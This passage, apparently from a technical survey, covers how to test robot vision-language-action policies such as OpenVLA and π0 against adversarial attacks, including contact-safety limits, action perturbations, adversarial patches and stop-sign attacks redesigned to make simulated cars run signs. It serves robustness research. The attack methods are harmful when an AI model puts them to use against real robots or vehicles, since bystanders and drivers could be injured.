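| NAD of 21% from the centre | 10.5 mm, or 210 mm/s | 56 mm/s |
| Full scale | 50 mm, or 1,000 mm/s | 270 mm/s |

These speeds apply to free movement, without motor limits or contact. They also depend on how the controller sets its goals. If it measured each new goal from the previous goal, the hand would lag behind but eventually reach the full commanded speed.

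Other controllers use different scales. BEHAVIOR's *osc controller*, from another simulator, defaults to 200 mm per command, so an NAD of 21% from the centre would be 42 mm instead of 10.5 mm. Deoxys, a controller library for physical robots, has the same movement scale as robosuite but twice the rotation scale. The commanded speed also depends on the command rate. A simulator can wait for OpenVLA before each step, but on a consumer graphics card the model outputs only about six actions a second. At that rate, the commanded speed for a 10.5 mm shift falls from 210 to 63 mm/s.

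### Speed and contact limits

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO (2025) revised it to include most of ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO 10218 covers workplaces that exclude the public and where the people are working adults, so it was not written for robots in home kitchens. Under the new edition, only an application can count as collaborative, not the robot itself, so an arm that is acceptable with a soft gripper may be unacceptable with a knife.

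ISO/TS 15066 sets its contact limits at the onset of pain, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. It distinguishes an impact, in which the force rises and falls quickly, from pinching, in which the force builds slowly and remains after the robot stops. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the revision made the method of limiting power and force mandatory but placed the pain thresholds for 29 body regions in an informative annex. Most of these limits are preliminary because they rely on unverified data from the literature, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*.

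To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers need a model of the collision. In the version that *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) attributes to ISO/TS 15066, the kinetic energy lost in the impact must not exceed the energy that the body part can absorb within the force limit:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2 \le \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

Here *v* is the speed of the robot relative to the person, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, *m*_H is its mass, and *m*_R is the robot's effective mass at the point of contact. For a given robot and body part, doubling the speed doubles the force. The robot's effective mass changes with its pose and includes the inertia of its spinning motors (Gingras, St-Jean and Plante, 2025, *Preliminary investigation of the design space of geared magnetorheological actuators*). An attack can therefore raise the force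 of a collision without changing the speed of the robot's hand, by putting the arm in a different pose.

The resulting speed limits vary widely. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* calculates an average limit of about 1.5 m/s for contact with the chest under its least cautious assumptions, which rule out clamping. It finds that the ISO formula may underestimate the risk where the robot might clamp a person.

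In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) measured the forces and pressures exerted by a screw-tightening KUKA arm. Using the stricter limits for pinching, they capped its speed at 50 mm/s near the head and lower legs, 100 mm/s near the hands, chest and upper arms, and 200 mm/s near the thighs. Their cap for the chest is about one-fifteenth of the calculated limit because the robot, tool and type of contact differ from those in the calculation.

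Under these caps, a commanded speed of 210 mm/s is too fast near any part of the body. The calculated actual speed of 56 mm/s is slightly too fast near the head and lower legs and acceptable elsewhere. ISO 10218 limits Class I to manipulators of at most 10 kg whose tool cannot exceed 250 mm/s, regardless of its safety functions. This limit is a condition for classifying robots, so a speed below it, such as 240 mm/s, is not automatically safe.

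The 56 mm/s is only the attack's contribution. If the policy was already moving the hand at 200 mm/s, the attack could raise its speed to 256 mm/s or lower it to 144 mm/s. NAD is the same in both cases, so a tester checking for limit violations has to record the total speed. The tester also has to measure the elbow separately, because it may hit somebody while the hand is almost still.

Measuring force alone is not enough either, because the threshold depends on the shape that makes contact. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* cites thresholds at the shoulder muscle of about 168 N for a wedge and 272 N for a cylinder. A test report should therefore state what the robot was holding and which part of it made contact.

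A deployed robot's speed limits and keep-out zones often work independently of the policy, so the tester should record both the policy's commands and what the robot did. If an attacked policy commands 1 m/s and the safety controller holds the arm to 0.1 m/s, the speed limit worked but the policy isn't robust. Recording only the actual speed would make the policy look harmless, and an owner might then install it on a robot without that controller.

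### Budgets on the action itself

A tester can also skip the image and perturb the action directly, to measure how much error the rest of the loop absorbs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, included five such perturbations in a study of 17. On LIBERO, π0's success rate fell from 96.0% without a perturbation to the following levels:

| Perturbation of the action | Size, where 1 is full scale | Success rate |
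|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | At most 0.04 | 63.5% |
| Jump to an extreme value | 5% probability | 52.7% |
| Sudden spike | 1, with 5% probability | 51.7% |
| Gaussian random noise | Standard deviation of 0.3 | 31.4% |
| Constant bias | 0.03 | 23.0% |

The constant bias was only a tenth of the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, yet it did more damage. A likely reason is that random errors partly cancel out, whereas a bias always pushes the same way. If nothing corrects them, the sum of *n* independent errors with standard deviation σ grows roughly as σ√*n*, and the sum of *n* equal errors *b* grows as *bn*. The two are equal when

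$$n = \left(\frac{\sigma}{b}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.3}{0.03}\right)^2 = 100$$

At 20 commands a second, the bias overtakes the noise after five seconds. An action budget that limits only the size of each error misses this, so it also needs a limit on the accumulated error, such as

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Big\|\sum_{s \le t} \delta_s\Big\| \le B \quad \text{for every } t$$

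If ε is 5 mm and *B* is 20 mm, an attacker could push the commands in one direction at full strength for four steps and would then have to stop or reverse.

The tester also has to decide how to combine shifts across axes and joints. If each of the three directions may shift by 5 mm, the hand can shift by about 8.7 mm (5√3) diagonally. A limit on the straight-line distance avoids this. Rotations need a separate limit or a conversion to distance based on the length of the tool.

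Equal budgets for different joint angles can have very unequal effects. An error of one degree at the base moves a hand 80 cm away by 14 mm, while the same error at the wrist moves a tool tip 10 cm away by less than 2 mm. A fair joint budget is therefore calculated from how far the hand or tool may move, using the robot's geometry.

### Gain

Control engineers have a measure that combines the size of a disturbance with the size of its effect. A system's gain is the smallest number γ for which

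$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|y_t\|^2}\ \le\ \gamma\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|^2}$$

holds for every disturbance δ, where *y* is the resulting deviation of the path and the robot starts with no deviation. A small γ means that the loop absorbs disturbances well.

A simple model shows what determines the gain. Suppose a bias moves the hand by *b* at each command, and the policy sees the deviation *d* and corrects a share *c* of it:

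$$d_{t+1} = (1-c)\,d_t + b$$

If a bias moves the hand by *b* at each command and the policy corrects a fraction *c* of the deviation, the deviation settles at *b*/*c*, and the gain is 1/*c*. With robosuite's defaults, Guo and colleagues' bias of 0.03 commands a shift of 1.5 mm along each axis, of which the arm should complete about 0.4 mm. If the policy corrects 5% of the deviation at each command, the hand ends up 8 mm off along each axis. If it corrects nothing, the deviation reaches 80 mm after ten seconds and keeps growing, so the gain is not finite.

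The tester can measure a second gain, from the image to the action, for example in millimetres of commanded movement per brightness level. The two measurements help locate a problem, because a policy may overreact to small image changes while the loop corrects most of the resulting errors, or it may react very little but never correct its position.

Gain suits free movement better than grasping, where a small increase in error can change the outcome abruptly. A hand that is 8 mm off may still close around a cup, but at 9 mm a finger may hit the rim and tip the cup over. A measured gain is also only a lower bound on the largest possible gain, because another disturbance might have a larger effect.

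The success rates in Guo and colleagues' table have the same limitation, because the noise was random or fixed in advance. An attacker could choose the direction of each error and make the largest errors during the grasp.

### Are actions the most fragile part?

The 17 perturbations in Guo and colleagues' study fall into four groups. Averaging the published success rates for π0 within each group gives the following:

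| Group | Examples | Number | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Noise, constant bias | 5 | 44% |
| Observations | Dead pixels, blur, rotated image | 6 | 63% |
| Environment | Extra objects, lighting, pushes to the arm | 3 | 75% |
| Instructions | Synonyms, changed sentence structure, distracting text | 3 | 81% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are the most fragile group. In a separate comparison, they express noise in every group as a percentage of the largest allowed value. Action noise of 2.5% reduced π0's success rate to 52.4%, and 5% reduced it to zero. π0 tolerated input noise better.

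However, the same percentage error does not disturb images and actions equally. The bias of 0.03 is 1.5% of the range from −1 to 1. With robosuite's default settings and no correction by the policy, it would move the hand about 14 cm diagonally in ten seconds and turn it by about 80 degrees. A 1.5% error in an image changes each colour value by about four levels and is replaced by the next image, whereas an action error leaves the arm in the wrong place until something moves it back.

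The ranking also depends on the strength chosen for each perturbation. Across the 17 perturbations as tested, π0's success rate was lowest, at 20.8%, when 10% of the image's pixels were turned black or white. Weaker pixel damage or a smaller bias could have changed the order.

Training provides better evidence for the conclusion. The researchers trained π0 on perturbed inputs and on the action noise that most increased its training loss, up to a limit of 0.03. Success with dead pixels rose from 20.8% to 93.8%, but success with the constant bias rose only from 23.0% to 42.3%. The average gain was 17.2 percentage points across all input perturbations and 8.0 across output perturbations. A policy can learn to ignore dead pixels because the rest of the image still shows the cup, but with a bias in its commands it has to notice the drift and steer against it. The comparison somewhat favors input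 perturbations, because training included many of the same kinds as the test.

Guo and colleagues offer a related theoretical explanation. When a policy is trained on fixed recordings, one error can lead it into situations the recordings do not cover, and its total error can then grow with the square of the number of steps. A policy trained by acting in its environment can learn to recover, and its total error grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

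These results may explain why NAD and failure rates were so poorly related in Wang and colleagues' tests. A bias of 0.03 is an NAD of at most 3% relative to the clean action, yet it made π0 fail in 77% of trials. Their patches produced NADs of 11–33% on OpenVLA. If OpenVLA is about as sensitive to a steady bias, most of those patches were far too strong for the failure rate to distinguish between them. To compare attacks, testers should include weaker ones or use measures that continue to rise after the task has failed, such as path deviation and contact force.

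π0 was also more robust than OpenVLA overall, with an average success rate 27.9 points higher. This ranking covers the 17 perturbations and doesn't extend to attacks designed for π0, since Tae and Lee's later patch made it fail almost every time.

BYOVLA, a defence that removes distracting regions from the image, raised π0's average success rate under visual perturbations by 4.0 points but did not measurably improve it under other perturbations, including those to actions.

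Guo and colleagues also tested a physical arm by disturbing its motor calibration and its communication link. They left out pushes to the arm, which could have damaged it. Under the action disturbances, the undefended policies often failed to grasp the bowl and occasionally knocked it over.

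## Checking that the attack is strong enough

A successful attack proves that a policy is weak within the budget. An unsuccessful one may only show that the tester picked a poor attack. Let *A* be the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and *F*(δ) the robot's failure rate under perturbation δ. The failure rate of whatever perturbation the tester finds is a lower bound on the worst case:

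$$F(\delta_{\text{found}}) \le \max_{\delta \in A} F(\delta) \le 1$$

If the attack makes the robot fail in 95% of trials, the worst-case failure rate is between 95% and 100%. If the robot fails in only 5% of trials, the worst case could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Repeating the trials with the same perturbation measures its effect more precisely but doesn't lower the 100% upper limit. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because it is a claim that no attack succeeds.

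### Defences that only blocked the search

Researchers working on image classifiers learned this from a series of failed defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted that year, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they left the classifier's weaknesses in place but gave the search no usable gradient, the signal for how to change each pixel. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and one partially, and reduced four to 0% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' method of training on attacked images, one of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients, kept 47% accuracy at about 8/255.

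Gradients can become useless in three ways. The model may contain an operation without a meaningful gradient, such as rounding. It may use random numbers, so a gradient computed for one draw is wrong for the next. Or it may run a network many times in a row, which can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or explode. Ordinary robot policies have all of these features, although they weren't added as a defence. OpenVLA sorts its actions into bins, while π0 starts from random noise and runs part of its network ten times to produce one chunk of actions.

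### A patch fitted to π0

In 2025, Guo and colleagues reported that π0 was more robust than the other policies they tested. In August 2026, Tae and Lee attacked π0 with a patch that covered about 2% of the wrist camera's image. They designed the patch on images from LIBERO-Spatial and used it unchanged on all four suites. π0 completed 95.0% of tasks without the patch, but the published rates imply that it succeeded in only about two of 1,200 episodes with it.

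Tae and Lee also tried a random patch and their own versions of two earlier attacks:

| What the patch was designed to change | Patch width in pixels | Share of otherwise solvable tasks broken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random colours) | 32 | 3.7% |
| The final actions | 32 | 13.2% |
| The image encoder's output | 64 | 25.3% |
| The first refinement step | 32 | 99.8% |

The random patch sat in the same place over the gripper, so hiding that part of the picture cannot explain the failures. A tester who tried only the attack on the final actions would have reported that π0 keeps about 87% of its successes under a white-box attack.

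In the most informative test, Tae and Lee varied how many of the ten refinement steps the search tried to disturb. With the patch size and other settings fixed, disturbing the first step made 99.8% of tasks fail, compared with 77.5% for the first three steps and 79.7% for the first five. The difference between three and five steps is too small to interpret, because results varied widely between random seeds. The drop from one step to three is surprising, since an error at the first step carries through all the later ones.

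They think the change to the patch that most disturbs the first step partly opposes the change that most disturbs the last, so adding the gradients cancels some of the signal. To test this, they removed the conflicting part of each gradient, which raised the success rate of the three-step attack from 92% to 100%, the five-step attack from 77% to 100%, and the ten-step attack from 14.9% to 30.9%. The 92% differs from the three-step figure in the main experiment, so this test probably used other seeds or tasks. Disturbing every step, which might seem the most thorough test, would have made π0 look robust.

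Other early steps are also vulnerable, however. When the search targeted one step at a time, attacking any of the first six made nearly all tasks fail, while attacking any of the last four made almost none fail. Tae and Lee chose the first step partly because it requires the least computation.

In five closely examined episodes, the attacked policy closed the gripper within seven control steps, compared with about 46 for the unattacked policy. The arm then kept moving with its gripper shut, and its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 cm.

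### Average case and worst case

The two findings on π0 conflict less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues did not search for π0's weaknesses when choosing their perturbations, and neither did Tae and Lee when choosing their random patch, which broke only 3.7% of tasks. Tae and Lee call π0's reported robustness "largely illusory". That is fair if a reader took robustness to mean resistance to an attacker, but too strong for what Guo and colleagues measured.

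Attacks suited to this kind of policy already existed. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (2024) presented white-box attacks on diffusion policies, which also turn random noise into actions over several steps.

A search through the full refinement process can also work. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) computed gradients through all the steps to design patches that push a robot in a chosen direction. On flow-matching policies, the patches pushed the actions the intended way in 70% to 100% of tests, depending on the task. Each patch covered a quarter of the image, though it could change each colour value by at most 64 levels. The policies were also much smaller than π0, so it is unclear which difference made the full-process search work. Pan and colleagues also got stronger results by disturbing all five of π0.5's steps than by attacking only its final actions.

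### Checks on the search

A tester who reports that a policy resisted an attack should run the following checks. Several come from the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list for classifiers.

| Check | Sign that the attack is too weak |
|---|---|
| Inspect the gradients | They are zero, or change completely with the policy's random noise |
| Try random perturbations of equal size | They do as much damage as the optimized one |
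| Add search steps and restarts | The failure rate keeps rising |
| Raise the budget | The failure rate does not rise, or stays below 100% with no limit |
| Try several objectives | Another objective does far more damage |
| Give each attack equal compute | The ranking of attacks changes |
| Fit the attack to the defence | The defence loses much of its benefit |
| Run a black-box attack | It beats the white-box attack |

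A zero gradient may come from the software around the model. Tai found that OpenVLA's standard image processing blocks gradients, and had to rewrite it to attack the policy. For a policy that starts from random noise, the tester should average the gradient over many noise samples, because the attacker will not know which sample the robot uses.

Stopping the search for an attack too early can hide a weakness. In *PASA-KV*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked FastWAM, a policy that builds on a model trained to predict how a scene will change. One of their patches, aimed at a single layer of the network, lowered the policy's success rate only from 92.4% to 91.0% when the patch was trained on 5,000 examples. The success rate fell to 15.5% after 10,000 examples and 9.5% after 20,000.

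Restarts matter because an attacker can keep the best of several patches, whereas papers often report the average. Against π0.5, Tae and Lee's version of the attack on the final actions broke an average of 34.7% of LIBERO-Spatial tasks over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points. These figures imply that one seed broke essentially every task and the other two almost none. Judged by its best patch, the attack succeeded, and the gap between it and Tae and Lee's own attack on π0.5 was much smaller than the gap between their averages.

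The attack's objective can matter as much as the number of steps. In another layer of FastWAM, a patch that targeted only the keys, which determine how much weight the network gives each part of its input, reduced the success rate to 0.0%. A patch that targeted both the keys and the values, which determine what information the network takes from each part, left it at 91.5%. The search should also include the patch's position. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), patches in regions the policy attended to succeeded more often than randomly placed patches, with all other settings fixed.

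Raising the budget helps distinguish a robust policy from a broken search. Tae and Lee limited how far the patch could depart from plain grey. It broke at most 8.2% of tasks at limits up to 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels), but 97% at 0.1. A test of this patch that stopped at 8/255 would have found almost nothing. The success at 0.1 shows the search works, which makes the low rates at smaller limits more credible, though a better search might still raise them.

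Attacks given the same number of search steps can use different amounts of compute. Tae and Lee gave every optimized attack 500 search steps. Each search step of the attack on the final actions has to run all ten refinement steps, so that attack used roughly ten times as much compute in that part of the network as the attack that beat it. However, all the attacks used the same step size, which may have suited some better than others. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attack's usual settings may work badly on a new target.

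They also advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Tae and Lee saved each attacked image as a JPEG of quality 50, which cut the patch's success rate to 2%. When they included the compression in the search, the rate rose to 28.7%. Compression still helped considerably, but the 2% figure applies to an attacker who didn't know about it.

Black-box attacks are useful mainly as a cross-check. If one beats a white-box attack with the same budget, the gradients are probably misleading. Tai compared PGD on OpenVLA with a black-box attack limited to 200 queries of the policy. PGD moved the actions further, by 0.72 to 0.92 on average across budgets, compared with 0.40 to 0.58 for the black-box attack at 8/255. Tai states the opposite in the text, but these are the reported figures. The comparison therefore showed no sign of misleading gradients, though 200 queries is a small search.

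Reusing a patch from another model is a weaker cross-check. Tae and Lee's patches for π0 made at most 8.9% of tasks fail on π0.5, although a patch designed for π0.5 made 99.3% fail. The same caution applies to Wu and colleagues' method, which left two other policies, LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy, with task success rates of 87.2% and 89.2%. They describe this as resistance that depends on the architecture, but it may also mean that a method developed on FastWAM works best on FastWAM.

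*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) gives a good example of such checks for an image classifier. It reports searches of 20 and 100 steps, a random search, attacks transferred from other models and an attack designed for that classifier. A policy that passed equally varied tests could still fail against an attack nobody has thought of.

### Certificates from added noise

A certificate avoids this problem, because it covers every perturbation within a budget, including ones nobody has tried. The most scalable method is randomized smoothing, according to Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. The tester makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the policy *f* on all of them and takes the most common action:

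$$g(x) = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{a}\ P\big(f(x+z) = a\big), \qquad z \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise. If the winning action has probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. The guarantee works because a small change to the image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, so most of the votes have to stay the same.

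Certified radii are tiny for camera images. If σ is 0.25 on a scale where full brightness is 1, which is already heavy noise, and 99% of the copies give the same action, the certified radius is 0.58. A full-frame change of 8/255 to OpenVLA's image has an L2 size of 12.2, about 21 times as large. Even turning one pixel from black to white has an L2 size of 1.73, which is outside the certified radius. Certifying the full-frame change with the same 99% agreement would take noise with a standard deviation more than five times the whole brightness range.

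The voting is also slow. Seferis and colleagues report that it usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each image. At OpenVLA's six actions a second, running 10,000 copies one after another would take 28 minutes for a single action. They show that using a hundredth or a thousandth as many copies can reduce the certified radius only slightly on average. The reduction is greatest when the copies all agree. At 99.9% confidence, 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of 3.8σ, but 100 certify only 1.5σ.

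The certificate applies only to the smoothed policy *g*, so it doesn't protect a robot that runs the original *f*. A policy that reliably reaches for the wrong cup can still be certified, because the certificate only guarantees that small perturbations won't change the winning action. Seferis and colleagues propose the method for robots that choose from a short list of commands, such as opening the gripper, and their guarantee covers changes to the image but not to the instruction. Their experiments tested the answers of vision-language models, not robots.

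π0's continuous actions rarely repeat exactly, so a vote among them has no natural winner. Kumar and colleagues' certificate for whole episodes avoids this by covering the outcome instead of each action. If a policy that adds fresh noise to every observation completes its task with probability *p*, then under any attack with a total L2 size of at most *B* over the episode,

$$P(\text{success}) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

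With *p* = 0.95, the certificate guarantees a success rate of at least 74% against an attack of total size σ, and at least 36% against one of size 2σ. An attack that changes every pixel in 300 OpenVLA frames by 8/255 has a total size of about 211. With σ = 0.25, that is 844σ, so the guaranteed success rate is effectively zero. The certificate therefore can't rule out that such an attack would succeed, though the attack may still fail.

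### A ceiling on capability and robustness

In May 2026, Tai published a theoretical limit on what any VLA can achieve. It uses mutual information, written *I*(*U*; *V*), which measures how much knowing *U* reveals about *V*. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Let *A*\* be an expert's action, *A* the policy's action on the clean image *X*, and *Ã* its action on the attacked image *X̃*. The theorem states that

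$$\underbrace{I(A^*; A)}_{\text{capability}} + \underbrace{I(A; \tilde A) - I(A; \delta)}_{\text{robustness}} \ \le\ H(A^*) + I(X; \tilde X)$$

*H*(*A*\*) is the task entropy, which measures how much the expert's actions vary. Tai concludes that any change to a policy's architecture must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget. The proof doesn't support this, because it consists of two separate limits added together:

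$$I(A^*; A) \le H(A^*) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(A; \tilde A) - I(A; \delta) \le I(X; \tilde X)$$

The policy's action can't reveal more information about the expert's action than that action contains. The clean and attacked actions can't share more information than the two images they come from, and subtracting *I*(*A*; δ), which is never negative, can't raise the total. An increase in one quantity doesn't tighten the limit on the other. If a suitcase may weigh at most 20 kg and cost at most €100, the two numbers can't add up to more than 120, but a heavier suitcase doesn't have to be cheaper. Tai's paper constructs a simple policy that reaches both limits at once, for noise that doesn't depend on the image.

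The budget is also too large to force a trade-off between capability and robustness. For OpenVLA on LIBERO, Tai estimates the task entropy at about 26 nats and the image term at about 5,000 nats for perturbations of up to 4/255. OpenVLA's seven outputs have 256 bins each and can carry at most 7 ln 256, or 38.8 nats, so its robustness score cannot exceed that. A policy with the highest possible capability and robustness would score about 65 nats in total, just over 1% of the budget. Tai also derives a tighter budget from OpenVLA's image encoder, 86 to 142 nats at 8/255, which is still more than 65.

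Likewise, no result in Tai's 48 tests of OpenVLA under PGD could have come close to the limit, so it means little that none exceeded it. The estimate of 5,000 nats also treats the perturbation as random noise. PGD computes its perturbation from the image, so the attacked image may retain much more information about the original, which would make the limit even looser.

The robustness score is hard to interpret. Its average stayed between 1.24 and 1.31 nats as the budget rose from 2/255 to 16/255, although in Tai's small closed-loop test OpenVLA went from five successes in six episodes to none. On LIBERO-Spatial at 8/255, a version of OpenVLA trained on attacked images scored 0.16 nats, compared with 1.37 for the original. A policy that always output the same action would score zero, even though no attack could change its actions.

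Experiments are therefore still needed to determine whether hardening a policy reduces its ordinary performance. According to Tai, training on attacked inputs usually lowers clean accuracy by 5–15%. Guo and colleagues hardened π0 with a loss of only half a percentage point, but they did not test it against attacks designed to defeat the hardened model.

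## Testing the whole control loop in simulation

Even the best search only shows how far an attack can push the policy's output. The robot's next movement also depends on its controller, when the policy takes in a new image, and whether the policy can correct its own mistakes. An open-loop test leaves out these factors because it runs the policy on recorded images, with and without the perturbation, and compares the outputs. A closed-loop test lets the policy move a real or simulated robot and records the result.

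Open-loop tests are fast, but they use recorded images that don't change in response to the policy's actions. These tests can mislead even without an attacker. In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT made coherent single predictions for a physical arm but didn't move it along stable paths.

### What shrinks an error

A robot rarely carries out a command exactly, because joint and force limits can weaken or redirect it. *ExecGap* (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between commanded and actual movement for OpenVLA in simulation. Without an attack, the hand moved on average 15 to 19 degrees away from the commanded direction. The paper's figures imply that the hand covered only about 2% of each commanded distance, probably because they compare metres with the policy's own units. With robosuite's default scale, the share would be between a third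 and a half.

Some policies smooth their own output. *ANNIE* (2025) found that attacks succeeded less often against ACT than against another policy, Baku, and attributed the difference to how ACT produces its actions, which dampens small variations and outliers.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* compared small action errors with and without replanning. Replanning often stopped an error from clearly growing but seldom made it shrink. The length of the test also matters. In a simple lifting task without replanning, errors clearly grew in 70% of states over 8 steps but in only 21% over 24 steps.

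### Recovery after an attack

In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how long a policy can be under attack and still recover. They showed OpenVLA-OFT a patch during LIBERO-Long tasks, removed it after varying lengths of time, and let the policy continue with clean images. For comparison, they added random errors to the actions, equal in size to those the patch caused. One set of errors changed direction with every chunk of eight actions, and the other kept the same direction throughout.

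| Time since the patch took effect | Recovery after the patch | After random errors | After errors in one fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 77.9% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 0.4 s | 70.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.8 s | 64.9% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2.0 s | 36.2% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

Each row covers 69 to 77 episodes. All three conditions would get the same score on a metric based on the size of the action error, but after two seconds the robot was in a much worse position with the patch. The patch seems to cause errors tailored to the situation, such as moving away from the object just before a grasp.

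*ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks driving models, subtracts the deviation that occurs without an attack from its closed-loop score. It counts an attack as successful only if the average excess stays above a threshold for several consecutive steps. Excess deviation at a single step may be noise, and an average over the whole run can hide a short but serious deviation.

### When the open-loop ranking is backwards

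In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) gives an example in which the policy with the best open-loop score performs worst. The policies receive an object's position as numbers instead of images. Malili trained them with random noise added to that position, which teaches them to rely on it less. The table shows results for diffusion policies that pick up a can in simulation.

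| Noise in training | Share of a position error that reaches the action | Success with perfect readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 6 mm | 53% | 88% |
| 9 mm | 35% | 76% |
| 12 mm | 25% | 65% |
| 18 mm | 14% | 38% |
| 24 mm | 9% | 22% |

A wrong reading hardly changes the action of the policy in the last row, so that policy is the most robust when judged one frame at a time, but it also fails most often.

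People who demonstrate a task steer towards the object, so the arm's position in their recordings indicates where the object is. A policy trained on noisy readings learns to use this clue. The open-loop test uses states from the demonstrations, so the clue stays accurate. In a closed loop, the policy steers the arm itself. If a constant sensor error makes it aim 10 mm too far left, the arm soon moves too far left, and its position then wrongly indicates that the object is there.

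Malili tested such constant errors on two tasks and two kinds of policy. All 15 policies that qualified for the comparison were more sensitive in the closed loop than their open-loop scores implied, and eight followed the error almost fully. The training noise may have caused the failures, since it predicts success just as well as the open-loop score does, but in either case low sensitivity to single frames did not protect the robot.

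### Stop signs

The best-known comparison of the two levels comes from driving. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested published attacks that use patterns on a stop sign to hide it from a car's object detector. Earlier papers had scored these attacks by the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues also checked whether the car stopped.

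They printed the altered signs at full size, set them up beside a road and filmed them from nine distance ranges between 45 m and 4 m to get a detection rate for each range. In a driving simulator, they randomly deleted detections of the sign to match those rates. The rest of the simulated car worked normally, with a tracker, planner and controllers based on real driving software.

Across five pairings of attack and detector, the per-frame success rate ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. A later table omits three combinations of detector and speed, apparently because the car also ran the unaltered sign in those cases, so the finding of no violations may cover fewer combinations than it seems to. Ten runs without a violation are also consistent with a true violation rate of up to 26%.

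The attacks failed because they worked at the wrong distances. A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car braking at 6 m/s² from 30 mph stops in 15 m. One attack on the detector YOLOv3 succeeded in 53.1% of frames, but the detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames taken from 15 to 20 m away. A tracker keeps an object until the detector has missed it several times in a row. If each miss is independent, the chance of six in a row at this 9.6% miss rate is less than one in a million.

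The highest per-frame figure, 71.2%, overstates the attack's effect because it is a plain average over all nine ranges, including those beyond 20 m, where the detector, YOLOv2, never found even an unaltered sign. By the same calculation, the unaltered sign has an "attack success rate" of 66.4%.

### Attacks designed around the whole car

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. Earlier attackers had optimized their patterns for all sign sizes equally. But a sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears *s* = *fL*/*D* pixels wide, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames that show the sign at size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*², so the sign looks small in most frames. The new attacks were optimized for this distribution of sizes. They also concentrated on the distances that matter, from where the detector can first detect the sign to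 where the car must start braking.

| Attack and detector | Original per-frame success | Redesigned per-frame success | Violations after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average. The redesigned attack in the last row fooled its detector in fewer frames than the original attack in the first row, but it made the car run the sign in most trials at 30 and 35 mph. The original attacks therefore caused no violations because of how researchers had designed them, and their results did not show that the car was safe.

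They also depended on hard braking. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the car needs about 36 m instead of 20 m to stop from 35 mph. The original attack on YOLOv5 then caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. An older attack on pedestrian detection, a patterned T-shirt used without redesign, led to collisions in about 47% of runs.

The simulation may have favoured the car because it deleted detections independently. Real misses probably come in clusters, since neighbouring frames look alike, and a cluster of misses makes a tracker drop an object. The researchers did not test commercial vehicles.

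Driving researchers have since built tests that score both the detector and the car's driving. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that records detector errors as well as collisions and how much of the route the car completes. For a robot arm, the equivalent of braking distance may be the last moment at which it can still correct a grasp.

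### What simulators offer and leave out

In simulation, a robot arm can hit a bystander thousands of times without hurting anybody. *BadWAM* (2026) also uses simulation because clean and attacked runs can start from identical scenes and testing every setting is practical.

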